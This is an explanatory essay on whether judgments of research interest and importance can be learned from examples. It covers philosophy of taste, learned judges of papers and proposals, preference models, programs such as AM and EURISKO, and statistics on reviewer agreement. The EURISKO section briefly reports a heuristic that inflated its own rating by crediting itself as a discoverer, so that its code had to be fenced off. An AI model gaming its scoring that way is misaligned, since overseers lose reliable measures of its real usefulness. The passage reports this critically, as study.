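# Can judgments of what is interesting or important be learned from examples?

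## What does it mean to learn a judgment of interest or importance from examples?

Taste in research is the ability to tell which ideas or works deserve attention before anyone knows how they will turn out. Editors use it to choose what to publish, funders to divide a budget, and scientists to pick problems. Most people with taste cannot write down the rule they follow, but acceptances, review scores, citations and ratings record their choices. Several research groups have used these records to train or prompt language models to make similar choices in new cases.

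Suppose an editor quickly ranks one abstract above another, and ten years later her field agrees with her. When a colleague asks why she preferred it, she says that it "opens something up". That may be true, but it does not help the colleague tell which of the next two abstracts opens something up. The editor's files would help more, because they contain thousands of past abstracts, each with her decision attached. A past case together with its verdict is an exemplar. The recorded verdict, such as "accepted" or "the more cited of the two", is the label. A learned judge is a model that someone has trained or prompted to score or compare ideas, usually with exemplars.

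The subject has become fashionable because language models now produce plausible ideas faster than anyone can assess them, so choosing among them is the scarce skill. In *Why We Like Things*, an essay on the technology industry's attachment to the word "taste", Nguyen (2026) observes that people who invoke taste often fail to explain what it is. She also reports that the literary scholar Leif Weatherby objects to the idea that taste is the last thing machines will lack, because language models already absorb human judgments of taste, from literary criticism to the ratings people give chatbot answers. It is harder to settle whether the models absorb the judgment itself or only its traces.

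### Four judgments in one verdict

"This one is better" can mean at least four things. A piece of work is interesting when its subject holds the attention of an informed reader. It is novel when nobody has done it before and it would surprise people who know the field. It is important when much else would have to change if it turned out to be right. It is well executed when its methods support its conclusions. People often fail to distinguish these qualities, partly because the best work tends to have all four.

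Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, drew similar distinctions in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He divided scientific merit into plausibility, scientific value and originality, and divided value into accuracy, systematic importance and the intrinsic interest of the subject. He used the discovery of Neptune to show that work can be strong on some of these criteria and weak on others. In 1846 astronomers found the planet very close to where calculations from the irregular motion of Uranus had placed it. The work was novel and beautifully executed, and a new planet interests almost everyone. Polanyi counted it among discoveries of the highest daring, but it changed little in physics and astronomy, and he judged it to be of "no great systematic importance".

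He also thought that strength in one quality can make up for weakness in another. In his view, physics studies dull objects but makes up for it with accuracy and theoretical scope, while biology is less exact but has a more interesting subject in living things. An editor's "accept" therefore combines several qualities, and nobody recorded how much each one counted. A model that learns to predict "accept" learns the same combination, and its score cannot show how much each quality contributed.

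One remedy is to separate the blended criteria before learning from them. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first scores each research proposal on six criteria (generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity), then learns how a particular researcher weighs them. Two researchers can accept the same scores for a pair of proposals and still choose different ones because they weigh the criteria differently.

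### Whose verdicts, and why examples

Learning from verdicts makes sense only if some verdicts are better than others. David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) is the classic defence of that idea. Hume grants that beauty lies in the mind of the beholder, but argues that some beholders are better judges than others. A true judge, he says, has good sense and delicate perception, has practised on many works and compared them with one another, and is free of prejudice. For Hume, the standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of such judges.

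Hume illustrates delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a hogshead of wine and call it good, but one detects a trace of leather and the other a trace of iron. The company laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. Hume adds that their palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the barrel, but this would have been harder to prove. Similarly, decisions to fund or publish research usually have to be made years before there is evidence of whether the idea was good, and that evidence may never come.

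Hume saw that it is hard to tell true judges from pretenders, and replied that this is a question of fact, to be argued over like any other. Anyone who assembles training data has to answer it in practice, and the answers are often looser than Hume's. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Hume's joint verdict of true judges, then treats citation counts as the verdict of the scientific community. But those counts include everyone who cites, however unpractised or prejudiced. Hume's view also gives weak support for relying on the verdict of scientists, because he trusted the long-run verdict on poets but thought the supposed decisions of science more subject than anything else to chance and fashion. He also allowed for blameless differences in taste, such as preferring Ovid at twenty and Horace at forty, so some disagreements have no right answer for a model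 to learn.

Polanyi gives the reason to use examples at all. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing far more energy to a metal wire than anyone thought possible. Polanyi wrote that the result, if true, would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists he asked could find no fault with the experiment, but none of them believed the result or thought the experiment worth repeating. Polanyi thought they missed nothing by ignoring it, so, like the editor, they judged well without being able to identify the flaw.

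*Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) explains how people can make judgments that they cannot fully put into words. When people recognise a face, they rely on many small features while attending to the whole, and they cannot list those features afterwards. Any description they give would fit millions of other faces. A textbook's list of symptoms is likewise useless to a medical student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside, and a taxonomist needs years of practice to classify new insects. Attending to the parts can even spoil the performance, as when a batsman misses the stroke because he looks at the bat instead of the ball.

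People pass on such knowledge by pointing at instances. Polanyi says this leaves a gap that the learner has to bridge by an intelligent effort, and a learner who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not say. In one experiment he cites, psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. They had learned from labelled examples without being able to state a rule, though they had learned only which syllables went with a shock and not what caused it.

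### Three ways to learn from exemplars

The simplest method is to put the examples in the prompt. The user shows a model some past cases with their verdicts, then asks for a verdict on a new case. The model's parameters don't change, so whatever it learns lasts only as long as the prompt. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried this in *TASTE*, using a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals with labels from experienced researchers. They compared a bare question, a written rubric, a set of examples, and examples together with the rubric. Examples improved on the rubric for some models but not for others. The models' written justifications often relied on rules of thumb, such as which techniques a particular researcher tends to like. Baig and colleagues concluded that the models were not using the examples to improve their judgment in a way that would generalise, and they used the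 rubric without examples for the benchmark.

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to raise the probability it gives to the known label of each training example. Training usually minimizes the penalty −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If the model gives four possible labels equal probability, p is 0.25 and the penalty is about 1.39; at p = 0.8 it falls to about 0.22. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, built judges of research this way. They reduced published articles to short pitches containing only the research question and its theoretical framing, and trained models to name the tier of the journal that had published each article: exceptional, strong, fair or limited.

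Their results partly support Polanyi. In management research, eleven leading models using criteria that experts had helped write chose the right tier 31.1% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. Models fine-tuned on 4,479 examples reached 55% to 59%. But the gap probably overstates how much taste the examples conveyed. Six of the eleven prompted models never used the lowest tier, so fine-tuning partly taught models where the field sets the boundaries between tiers. When Gong and colleagues asked only which of two pitches came from the higher tier, one model was correct on 76.0% of pairs before fine-tuning and 84.3% after.

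Training on pairwise preferences starts from comparisons of that kind. People find it easier to say which of two ideas is better than to give either a mark out of ten, and Hume already held that only comparison teaches us how much praise a work deserves. The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item a score s and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at

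P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))).

Suppose the first abstract has a score of 1.2 and the second 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 0.69, that the editor will choose the first abstract. The probability depends only on the difference, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same result, and equal scores give exactly one half.

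To train a judge, the developer has a neural network produce the scores and applies the same −log p penalty to each recorded choice. If the editor chose the first abstract, the penalty is about 0.37 and the scores move a little further apart. If she chose the second, the penalty is about 1.17 and the correction is more than twice as strong. After training on many thousands of pairs, the network can score an abstract it was not trained on. Developers call such a network a reward model when they use its scores to select outputs or to train another model. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that all the items lie on a single scale from worse to better, so if one expert prizes novelty and another importance, it treats their disagreement as noise around that scale.

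Preference training does not require this formula. Tong and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Their judge reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, writes out its reasoning and picks one. It earns a reward of 1 if it picks the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. The natural measure for such a judge is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it picks the item labeled better. Random guessing scores 50%. Tong and colleagues ask each question twice, with the order reversed, and give credit only when both answers are right. Under this rule, random guessing scores 25% and always picking the first paper scores zero.

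### Held-out tests and proxies

A model can score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them, so developers hold some examples back and measure accuracy on those. A held-out test proves more when its cases differ more from the training cases. The easiest test uses a random sample from the same dataset. Tong and colleagues also test on papers from a later year, on fields absent from training, and on review scores and online attention in place of citations. Staying accurate under such changes is called transfer, and it is better evidence of judgment than a high score on cases similar to the training examples.

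Language models are harder to test because they are trained on much of the internet, so their training data may already include a "new" paper or discussion of its success. Gong and colleagues therefore tested only on articles published after 30 June 2025, but they acknowledge that they cannot check what data went into the commercial models they compared.

Importance can't be measured directly, so researchers label examples with a measurable proxy, and a held-out test cannot correct a bad label. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the total number of citations it can expect over all future years, though they admit that citations are an imperfect signal and that some influential papers attract few at first. Gong and colleagues object that citations depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks. They prefer the journal's tier, which they also treat as a proxy rather than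 as true quality. *IdeaTaste* (2026) introduces a benchmark that compares the proposals a model writes with what a research community goes on to publish. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) uses a majority vote of expert raters as its label. Baig and colleagues rely on human preferences because much safety research has no outcome to check against, and they keep only the pairs on which agreement is likely, since experts often disagree.

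Because the held-out labels come from the same proxy as the training labels, they can't reveal the proxy's faults. If a field cites papers on a fashionable method more than they deserve, a judge trained on citations will favour the method, and its ratings will look correct when tested on held-out citations. Testing against a different proxy helps only to the extent that the two proxies have different faults.

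### Two ways to match a verdict

A model can match past verdicts because it has learned what the judges valued, or because it has learned something that merely correlates with their verdicts. Suppose that every abstract the editor accepted opened up a new line of work and began with a confident sentence, and that every abstract she rejected did neither. A model that detects new lines of work and a model that detects confident first sentences will both agree with her on every past case. They will differ only on an abstract that has one feature without the other.

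Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested this pattern with moral values instead of research taste. They showed language models 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user who always preferred, for example, the option that avoided harm, which was always written in formal language. Then they swapped the styles, so that the option that avoided harm was informal and the other was formal, and asked the models to predict the user's choice. Across nine models, the predictions followed the value only 30% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Explicitly telling the models to go by the value raised the figure somewhat, but it stayed below 50%.

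The models made no error about the examples, since both readings fitted every one of them. The experiment measured which reading a model defaults to when the examples fit both, and it used examples in a prompt, not thousands of training cases. A large archive of real verdicts contains some cases that separate the two readings, such as a fertile idea with a dull opening or a barren idea with an interesting one. Each judge has to be tested to find out whether the archive contains enough of these cases and whether training makes use of them.

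## Can interestingness be written down as a rule instead?

A written rule would avoid the trouble with ambiguous examples, because anyone could see which feature it rewards. People have tried to write one for more than fifty years, first for social theories and later for programs that explore mathematics.

### Denying what the audience assumes

Davis (1971), in *That's Interesting!*, examined many well-known social theories and concluded that each one denied something its audience took for granted. He could put all of them in the form "what seems to be X is in reality non-X". Readers respond "that's obvious" to a claim that only confirms what they believe, and "so what?" to a claim that would change nothing they do.

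Davis sorted the theories into twelve types. In one type, something that looks individual turns out to belong to a larger whole. Suicide seemed to be an individual act until Émile Durkheim argued that it was, more importantly, a process characteristic of a society. In another type, something that looks like a single thing turns out to have several parts. Max Weber split social stratification, which people had treated as a single hierarchy, into economic class, status and political power. Each type also has a reverse. For example, Freud traced dreams, jokes and slips of the tongue, which had seemed unrelated, to the same instinctual drives.

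This explains why a correct and careful paper can still be dull. But Davis chose theories that were already widely known, and he did not check whether forgotten theories have the same form. Many of them probably do, since it is easy to write a sentence that denies a common belief. Lord Rayleigh's hydrogen result also denied one, and physicists ignored it because they held that belief too firmly. So the denied belief has to be one that readers hold weakly enough to give up, and anyone applying the rule has to know which beliefs those are. That knowledge is a large part of an editor's taste, and the rule does not supply it.

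Davis also separated interest from truth, observing that a theory can stay interesting after someone has refuted it. Sato (2025), in *Interestingness First Classifiers*, found a similar difference between interest and accuracy when a language model compared pairs of measurements and picked the more interesting predictor. For predicting whether an office is occupied, it picked humidity, which is about 85% accurate, over whether the lights are on, which is about 99% accurate. On some datasets its first choice predicted nothing, because features that look useless would be surprising if they worked but usually don't work.

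### AM and its heuristics

Douglas Lenat's program AM, the subject of his 1976 thesis, explored elementary mathematics using about 250 hand-written heuristics, or rules of thumb. It began with 115 basic concepts, mostly about sets. Lenat (1979), in *AM article for AI Handbook*, explains how AM chose its next task. It kept a list of possible tasks, such as "find examples of primes", and every heuristic that proposed a task had to attach a reason. AM combined the reasons for each task into a numerical rating and always carried out the task rated highest.

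One of AM's heuristics was to look at extreme cases. AM had just defined the divisors of a number, so it looked at numbers with very few divisors. It found no numbers with zero divisors and only one number, 1, with exactly one. It found 24 numbers with two divisors, which are the primes, and no obvious pattern among them. It found 11 numbers with three divisors, and all of them were perfect squares, such as 49. AM took their square roots, found that each root seemed to have exactly two divisors, and raised the ratings of all the concepts involved. As in Davis's account, AM gave credit to something that earlier beliefs gave no reason to expect.

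In a couple of hours AM defined about 300 new concepts, half of them well known to mathematicians. It conjectured that every number has a unique prime factorization and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. In one experiment Lenat made AM alternate between its top-rated task and a random one, and it took twice as long. That is roughly the expected slowdown if the random tasks achieved almost nothing, so the ratings did seem to help AM choose productive tasks.

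The longer AM ran, the less its heuristics helped. It never mastered remainders, greatest common divisors or exponentiation, and its number theory stalled. Lenat at first blamed the fixed set of heuristics, which suited the starting concepts better than the later ones.

Lenat later added a less flattering explanation of AM's success. AM stored each concept as a short program, written in the language Lisp, that tested whether something was an example of the concept. It made new concepts by editing these programs, for instance by replacing "set" with "list" in the test for a set of sets. Common mathematical ideas happen to be short in Lisp, so a small edit often turned one useful idea into another. In *EURISKO*, the 1983 paper on AM's successor, Lenat wrote that this made AM's success look "much more like a fluke". When definitions grew from two lines to half a page, the same edits produced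 useful concepts less often.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complained that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, themselves asked where the meaning of AM's concepts "really resides". If much of that meaning was in Lisp, AM is weak evidence for its heuristics, because even a mediocre rule for choosing among ideas will seem to choose well when most of the ideas are sensible.

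EURISKO could also write new heuristics and score them by how useful they had been. One of the first rose almost to the maximum score, and Lenat could not see why. The heuristic was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture. Lenat eventually stopped the program from changing a small part of its code. So even when people can read a scoring rule, a program that optimises for the score may find a way to raise it without doing anything useful.

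### Compression progress

AM's ratings came from hundreds of separate rules. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a single quantity in their place, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, restate and extend the idea. Suppose an observer stores everything it has seen in as few bits as it can. The total length L has two parts:

L = bits to describe the observer's model + bits to describe the data, given the model

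An object is interesting to the extent that studying it makes L smaller:

compression progress = L before learning − L after learning

Dividing the improvement in compression by the time spent gives the rate of improvement. The following example uses three strings of 1,000 bits each, and its program lengths are rough guesses.

| String | Bits before | Bits after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
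| 010101..., a pattern the observer already knows | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| A 1 at every prime position, a rule the observer does not yet know | 650 | 100 | 550 |

The coin tosses contain nothing to learn, so studying them can't shorten their description. The alternating string's description is already as short as it will get. The third string has 1s at its prime positions, which make up 168 of the 1,000. An observer who has noticed only how rare the 1s are needs about 650 bits to describe it. Once the observer finds the rule, a short program that tests for primes can replace the string, saving about 550 bits. If finding the rule takes ten minutes, compression improves by about 55 bits a minute, and afterwards the string is as boring as the alternating one. A rule that rewarded unpredictability alone would rank the coin tosses first. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, because a program that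 seeks out whatever it can't predict will get stuck watching static.

So the formula distinguishes learnable patterns from noise and from what is already familiar, but it can give the same value to an important pattern and an unimportant one. If the primes were replaced with positions chosen by an arbitrary program that nobody has a reason to care about, the progress would still be 550 bits, provided that program was also 100 bits long and produced 1s equally often. Primes matter because so much of number theory depends on them, and the string doesn't include that information.

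Herrmann and Schmidhuber partly answer this by judging a new object together with everything the observer has already stored, so an object scores well if it also shortens the description of old data. Primes would then score higher than the arbitrary rule for an observer whose records were full of factorizations. This is close to what Polanyi called systematic importance. But their measure still counts every bit equally. Whether a common drug causes birth defects is a yes-or-no question, so learning the answer may save almost no bits, while a better model of the static on an old recording could save millions.

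The formula also can't guide the choice of what to study, because the observer learns how much progress an object allows only after doing the work. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore redefine interestingness as a prediction of future progress from past progress. They prove that, under their assumptions, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and they find the same trend in experiments with three simple computing systems. Lenat had drawn nearly the opposite lesson for his own program. He thought that a research field often appears to stagnate between bursts of discovery, and that anyone who leaves as soon as progress levels off will make only superficial discoveries. The two views are compatible if the bursts in real fields come from outside, through new instruments or borrowed ideas, because the proof is about a fixed string and doesn't account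 for outside influences.

### Asking a model, or learning the formula

In 2023 Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune used a language model, instead of a written rule, to judge what is interesting. Their system, OMNI, prompts the model to predict which tasks people would find interesting and uses the answers to choose what an artificial agent should learn next. The idea is that a model trained on human writing has already learned what people consider new and worthwhile. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice, but they doubt how far it generalises. A machine may learn nothing from something that would teach a person, because its existing knowledge is different. It is also unclear whether the model can tell a promising direction from a dead end in areas where people have not developed intuitions.

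Others still used a formula but had a computer search for it. The starting point was HR, a mathematics program that rated concepts with short hand-written measures (Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh, 2000). *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) re-implemented five of these measures. Parsimony is 1 divided by the number of inputs and outputs a concept has, so "is prime" scores 1 and "divides", which relates two numbers, scores 1/2. Comprehensibility is 1 divided by the number of steps it took to build the concept. Applicability is the share of known cases that are examples of the concept. For "is prime" it is 0.4 on the numbers from 1 to 20, because 8 of them are prime. Novelty depends on how many other concepts have exactly the same examples, and productivity on how many later concepts use this one.

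Each measure has an obvious weakness. For example, comprehensibility penalises anything deep, and productivity is unknown when a concept is new. To test the measures, Tsoukalas and colleagues built FERMAT, an environment in which a program defines concepts, makes conjectures and tries to prove them. The program earns a point each time it rediscovers an item from a fixed list. For number theory, the list has 180 items from an introductory textbook. The researchers then had a language model write interestingness measures as short Python programs, and repeatedly kept the ones that earned the most points and asked the model to improve them. One version of this search followed an existing method called FunSearch. The other, EvoAbstract, also collected useful pieces of code for later programs to reuse.

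The table gives the average number of listed items found in a 60-second run, from three different sets of starting concepts.

| Way of choosing concepts | Zero and successor | Basic arithmetic | A finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| Parsimony | 4.94 | 4.85 | 2.56 |
| Applicability | 4.95 | 5.71 | 2.89 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
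| HR measures, equally weighted | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4o's measures, average of 64 | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

A preference for simple concepts, called comprehensibility, beat every other hand-written measure, and combining it with the others at equal weight gave worse results. Measures that GPT-4o wrote without feedback did little better than chance on average. With feedback, the search that started from arithmetic found more than twice as many items as comprehensibility did, including powers and primality. Adding reusable code to the search, as EvoAbstract does, made no clear difference. EvoAbstract did better on one starting set and worse on two, and its results varied widely between runs on the set where it did better.

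But the search maximised the same score that the table reports, on the same list of items. The results show that feedback can tune a measure to guide the program towards the concepts in a known textbook, but they leave open whether the measure would give a high score to a good concept that no textbook contains. Even the best measures scored equality so highly that the program produced a great many redundant or empty statements about it.

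### Fitting the rule to mathematicians' choices

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested such measures against choices that mathematicians had made, whereas other researchers ask people to rate problems directly. Most of the data came from Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics whose contributors list the main results of each file. Gangloff paired theorems from the same subfield, one listed as a main result and one not, and recorded how often each measure ranked the main result higher (its pairwise accuracy).

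The ratio of proof length to statement length, which some recent systems use as their only measure of interest, was right 68.5% of the time. It fails when an interesting theorem has a short proof, such as Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, or when a routine calculation is long. The height of the chain of earlier results beneath a theorem was right 72.5% of the time, and a weighted sum of features of the statement and proof was right 78.3% of the time. A language model that saw only the statement scored 75.9%, and combining it with the weighted sum raised the score to 81.3%. The model dates from 2024, so a current one might do better.

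The weighted sum is a written rule, since anyone can see that it gives higher scores to proofs that are long for their statement, rest on many layers of earlier results, and draw on several subfields. But the weights came from examples. Gangloff also fitted one set of weights to three kinds of choice at once: main results, entries on curated lists, and named theorems. This shared set kept between 91% and 99% of the predictive signal of separately fitted weights.

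The weights also worked in another library, Metamath, on theorems from a famous list of 100. They were right 76.9% of the time, compared with 77.8% for weights fitted to Metamath itself. On results with names that don't refer to a person, mostly elementary laws such as the commutative law, they were right only 41.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. These laws have shallow proofs, so a rule that rewards depth ranks them low however much mathematics relies on them.

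The rule also needs a finished proof, which nobody has when choosing what to work on. On ordinary research papers, a rule using only features of the statement was right 52.9% of the time when picking the results that authors mention in their introductions, while the language model was right 66.9% of the time. The rule also could not reliably pick the real theorem from a group of duller variants. It succeeded in 33% of groups, compared with 21% by chance, and that gain disappeared on kinds of variant that were not in its training data.

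It did poorly on definitions too. Features available when someone writes a definition identified the main ones 60.9% of the time, and measures of their use in later work reached 67.7%. Gangloff suggests that an exploring program should keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use. AM had to rate each new definition before anyone had used it.

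## How far do expert judges agree with one another?

Gangloff's weights and the other learned judges described so far all came from people's choices. If the same people would have chosen differently on another day, or if another group of experts would have, then part of what a model learns from those choices is accidental. The most direct way to measure that part is to have two groups of experts judge the same work separately, as several computer science conferences have done.

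### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, received 1,678 submissions. Its program chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, split the reviewers into two groups at random and sent about a tenth of the papers to both. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the groups reached different decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that both groups reviewed, or 25.9%.

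Most of the papers the two committees agreed on were ones they both rejected. The committees accepted papers 87 times in total, and in 43 of those cases (49.4%) the other committee rejected the paper. So a second committee would have replaced about half of the conference's accepted papers. The sample is small, so the true share could be as low as a third or above 60%.

The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, compared two committees' decisions on 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, compared with 35.1% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. The 23.0% figure counts as agreements 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the first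 reviews. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, excludes these papers and gets a disagreement rate of 26.6%, close to the 2014 figure.

The committees agreed least about which papers were the best. One highlighted 29 papers and the other 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed the senior reviewers the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions had differed. The reviewers called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers, stood by their own decision in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in only 7%.

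Hannah Bast ran a smaller version of the NIPS experiment at the algorithms conference ESA in 2018, with two committees reviewing all 51 submissions to one track. In *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment*, she reports that 58% of the papers accepted by one committee were also accepted by the other. Each committee had 17 to 20 clear rejects, none of which the other committee considered accepting. Nine papers were clear accepts in one committee, and the other rejected four of them. Verdicts like these can teach a model to recognise very weak papers more reliably than the best ones.

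Newer studies use public review scores to estimate how a second committee would decide. Huang simulated second committees for ICLR, another machine learning conference, and found that they would have changed 20% to 25% of decisions between 2017 and 2025. This is probably slightly too low, since the same method underestimated the disagreement in the 2021 experiment when it assumed four reviewers per paper. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) uses the scores that reviewers gave before reading one another's reviews. It estimates that the correlation between two reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027, as the number of papers grew from 4,833 to 40,458. In its simulation of the 2027 conference, new reviewers would accept only 47% of the papers accepted the first time.

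Huang found no robust upward trend in disagreement, but used final scores, which reviewers had often revised after discussion. Arbuzov and colleagues also see no trend in final scores. They attribute most of the sudden drop in 2027 to a coarser rating scale and fewer reviews per paper.

### Correcting for chance

Percentages of agreement are hard to compare when most papers are rejected. The decisions from 2014 show why.

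| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 22 + 101 = 123 papers, or 74.1%. But Committee 1 rejected 123 papers, so a rule that rejected everything would have agreed with it just as often. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

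Committee 1 accepted 25.9% of the papers and Committee 2 accepted 26.5%. If both had decided at random at those rates, they would on average have both accepted 6.9% of the papers and both rejected 54.5%, agreeing on 61.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613), or about 0.33. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the rule that rejects everything gives 0. The same calculation for all 882 papers in 2021 gives about 0.34.

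Single reviewers agree with one another less than committees do, since committees pool several opinions. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean kappa of 0.17, based on only 26 of its 70 results. In the other 44, which used correlation-based measures, about 34% of the variation in scores came from differences between manuscripts and the rest from disagreement. Both figures may be too high. Larger studies among the 44 found less agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies were published mainly when they found high agreement.

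Grant reviewers do no better. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. For a single reviewer, the share of variation due to the applications, called the reliability r, was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging k independent reviewers raises it to

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.18, the average of four reviewers' scores has a reliability of about 0.47. It takes 14 reviewers to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, and eight at the funder with the highest r. The funders used between three and five reviewers on average.

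Reviewers find it especially hard to agree on importance. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019), 412 scientists scored 48 proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. Rating a proposal's significance with a reliability of just 0.5 would take about 17 to 21 reviewers. Only the rating of the investigator would take fewer than ten. All 48 proposals eventually won funding, some after revision, so agreement would probably be higher on a set that included proposals with no chance of funding.

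### The agreement ceiling

Disagreement among reviewers limits how well anything else can agree with them, as *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) points out for language models. In a simple case the limit can be calculated. Suppose two judges each pick the better of two abstracts, one of which really is better. Each judge is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of pairs on which they agree is

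A = p² + (1 − p)²

Multiplying out gives 2A − 1 = (2p − 1)². If the judges are right more often than wrong, then

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

For A = 0.75, the square root is about 0.71 and p is about 0.85. A perfect judge always picks the better abstract, but the label is correct only 85% of the time, so the judge scores 85%, which is the agreement ceiling. Using the majority vote of three judges as the label raises this ceiling.

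| How often two judges agree | Ceiling with one judge's label | Ceiling with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 81% |
| 75% | 85% | 94% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

Beygelzimer and colleagues mention a survey in which co-authors ranked their own joint papers and disagreed about a third of the time. By this formula, a perfect judge would match one co-author's ranking of two papers about 79% of the time.

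A model can match expert judges' labels more often than the judges agree with each other. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses agreement between independent reviewers at 46 conferences as its human benchmark, which is a sensible way to test whether a model does as well as another reviewer. But if judges agree 75% of the time, a model that matches 75% of their labels is only as accurate as one judge. A model that matches 80% would be right about 92% of the time, assuming the judges' errors and the model's are all independent.

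Real judgments break these assumptions, partly because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose half the pairs are so easy that every judge gets them right, and the other half are so close that judges choose at random. Two judges will agree on 75% of all pairs, but even a perfect judge will match only 75% of the labels, because nobody can predict the random choices. If errors are independent on each pair but difficulty varies, the ceiling lies between the agreement rate A and the value from the formula, here between 75% and 85%. The many borderline cases at NeurIPS suggest that the ceiling is often closer to the lower end.

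Judges may also make the same mistakes. If both overrate papers from famous laboratories, they will agree more often, and the formula will overstate how often they are right. A model that copies the bias can match more labels than a perfect judge would. Judges may differ in skill too. A flawless judge and one who is right 75% of the time also agree on 75% of pairs, but the ceiling is 100% on the first judge's labels and 75% on the second's. The formula also doesn't apply directly to decisions like those at NeurIPS, where rejecting every paper matches about three quarters of the labels.

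Developers can raise the highest score a model can reach by dropping the pairs on which experts disagree, as Baig and colleagues did with AI safety proposals. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but the score no longer covers the contested cases.

### Noise and differences in values

The derivation also assumes that one abstract really is better. Suppose ten experts compare a novel idea of narrow interest with a familiar one that would matter more if it worked, and six choose the novel one. If they split because they were tired or read too quickly, asking them again next month will produce a different six, and asking a hundred more experts will give a clearer answer. If six value novelty more and four value importance more, the same six will choose the novel idea next month, and a larger panel from the same field will still split about 60 to 40. In that case, averaging the votes measures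 how common each view is, and a panel from another field might reverse the result.

Hesselberg and colleagues divide noise in reviewers' scores into three kinds, following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors. Some reviewers give higher scores to everything, some are consistently harsher on certain kinds of proposal, and any reviewer may score the same proposal differently on another day. Asking judges only to compare items removes the first kind of noise, and averaging removes the third. Consistent harshness towards one kind of work may be prejudice, or it may reflect a defensible view of what research is for.

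Ordinary review records rarely show whether reviewers disagree out of carelessness or conviction. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for generous and harsh reviewers, half the variation in NeurIPS scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share. Separating carelessness from conviction within that half would require the same people to review the same papers twice. Cortes and Lawrence suggest scoring clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately and having the committee agree on how to weigh them. The committee would still have to decide what matters most, but it would do so openly. Some disagreement is worth keeping, because reviewers who all think alike may miss the same things.

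### Consistent models

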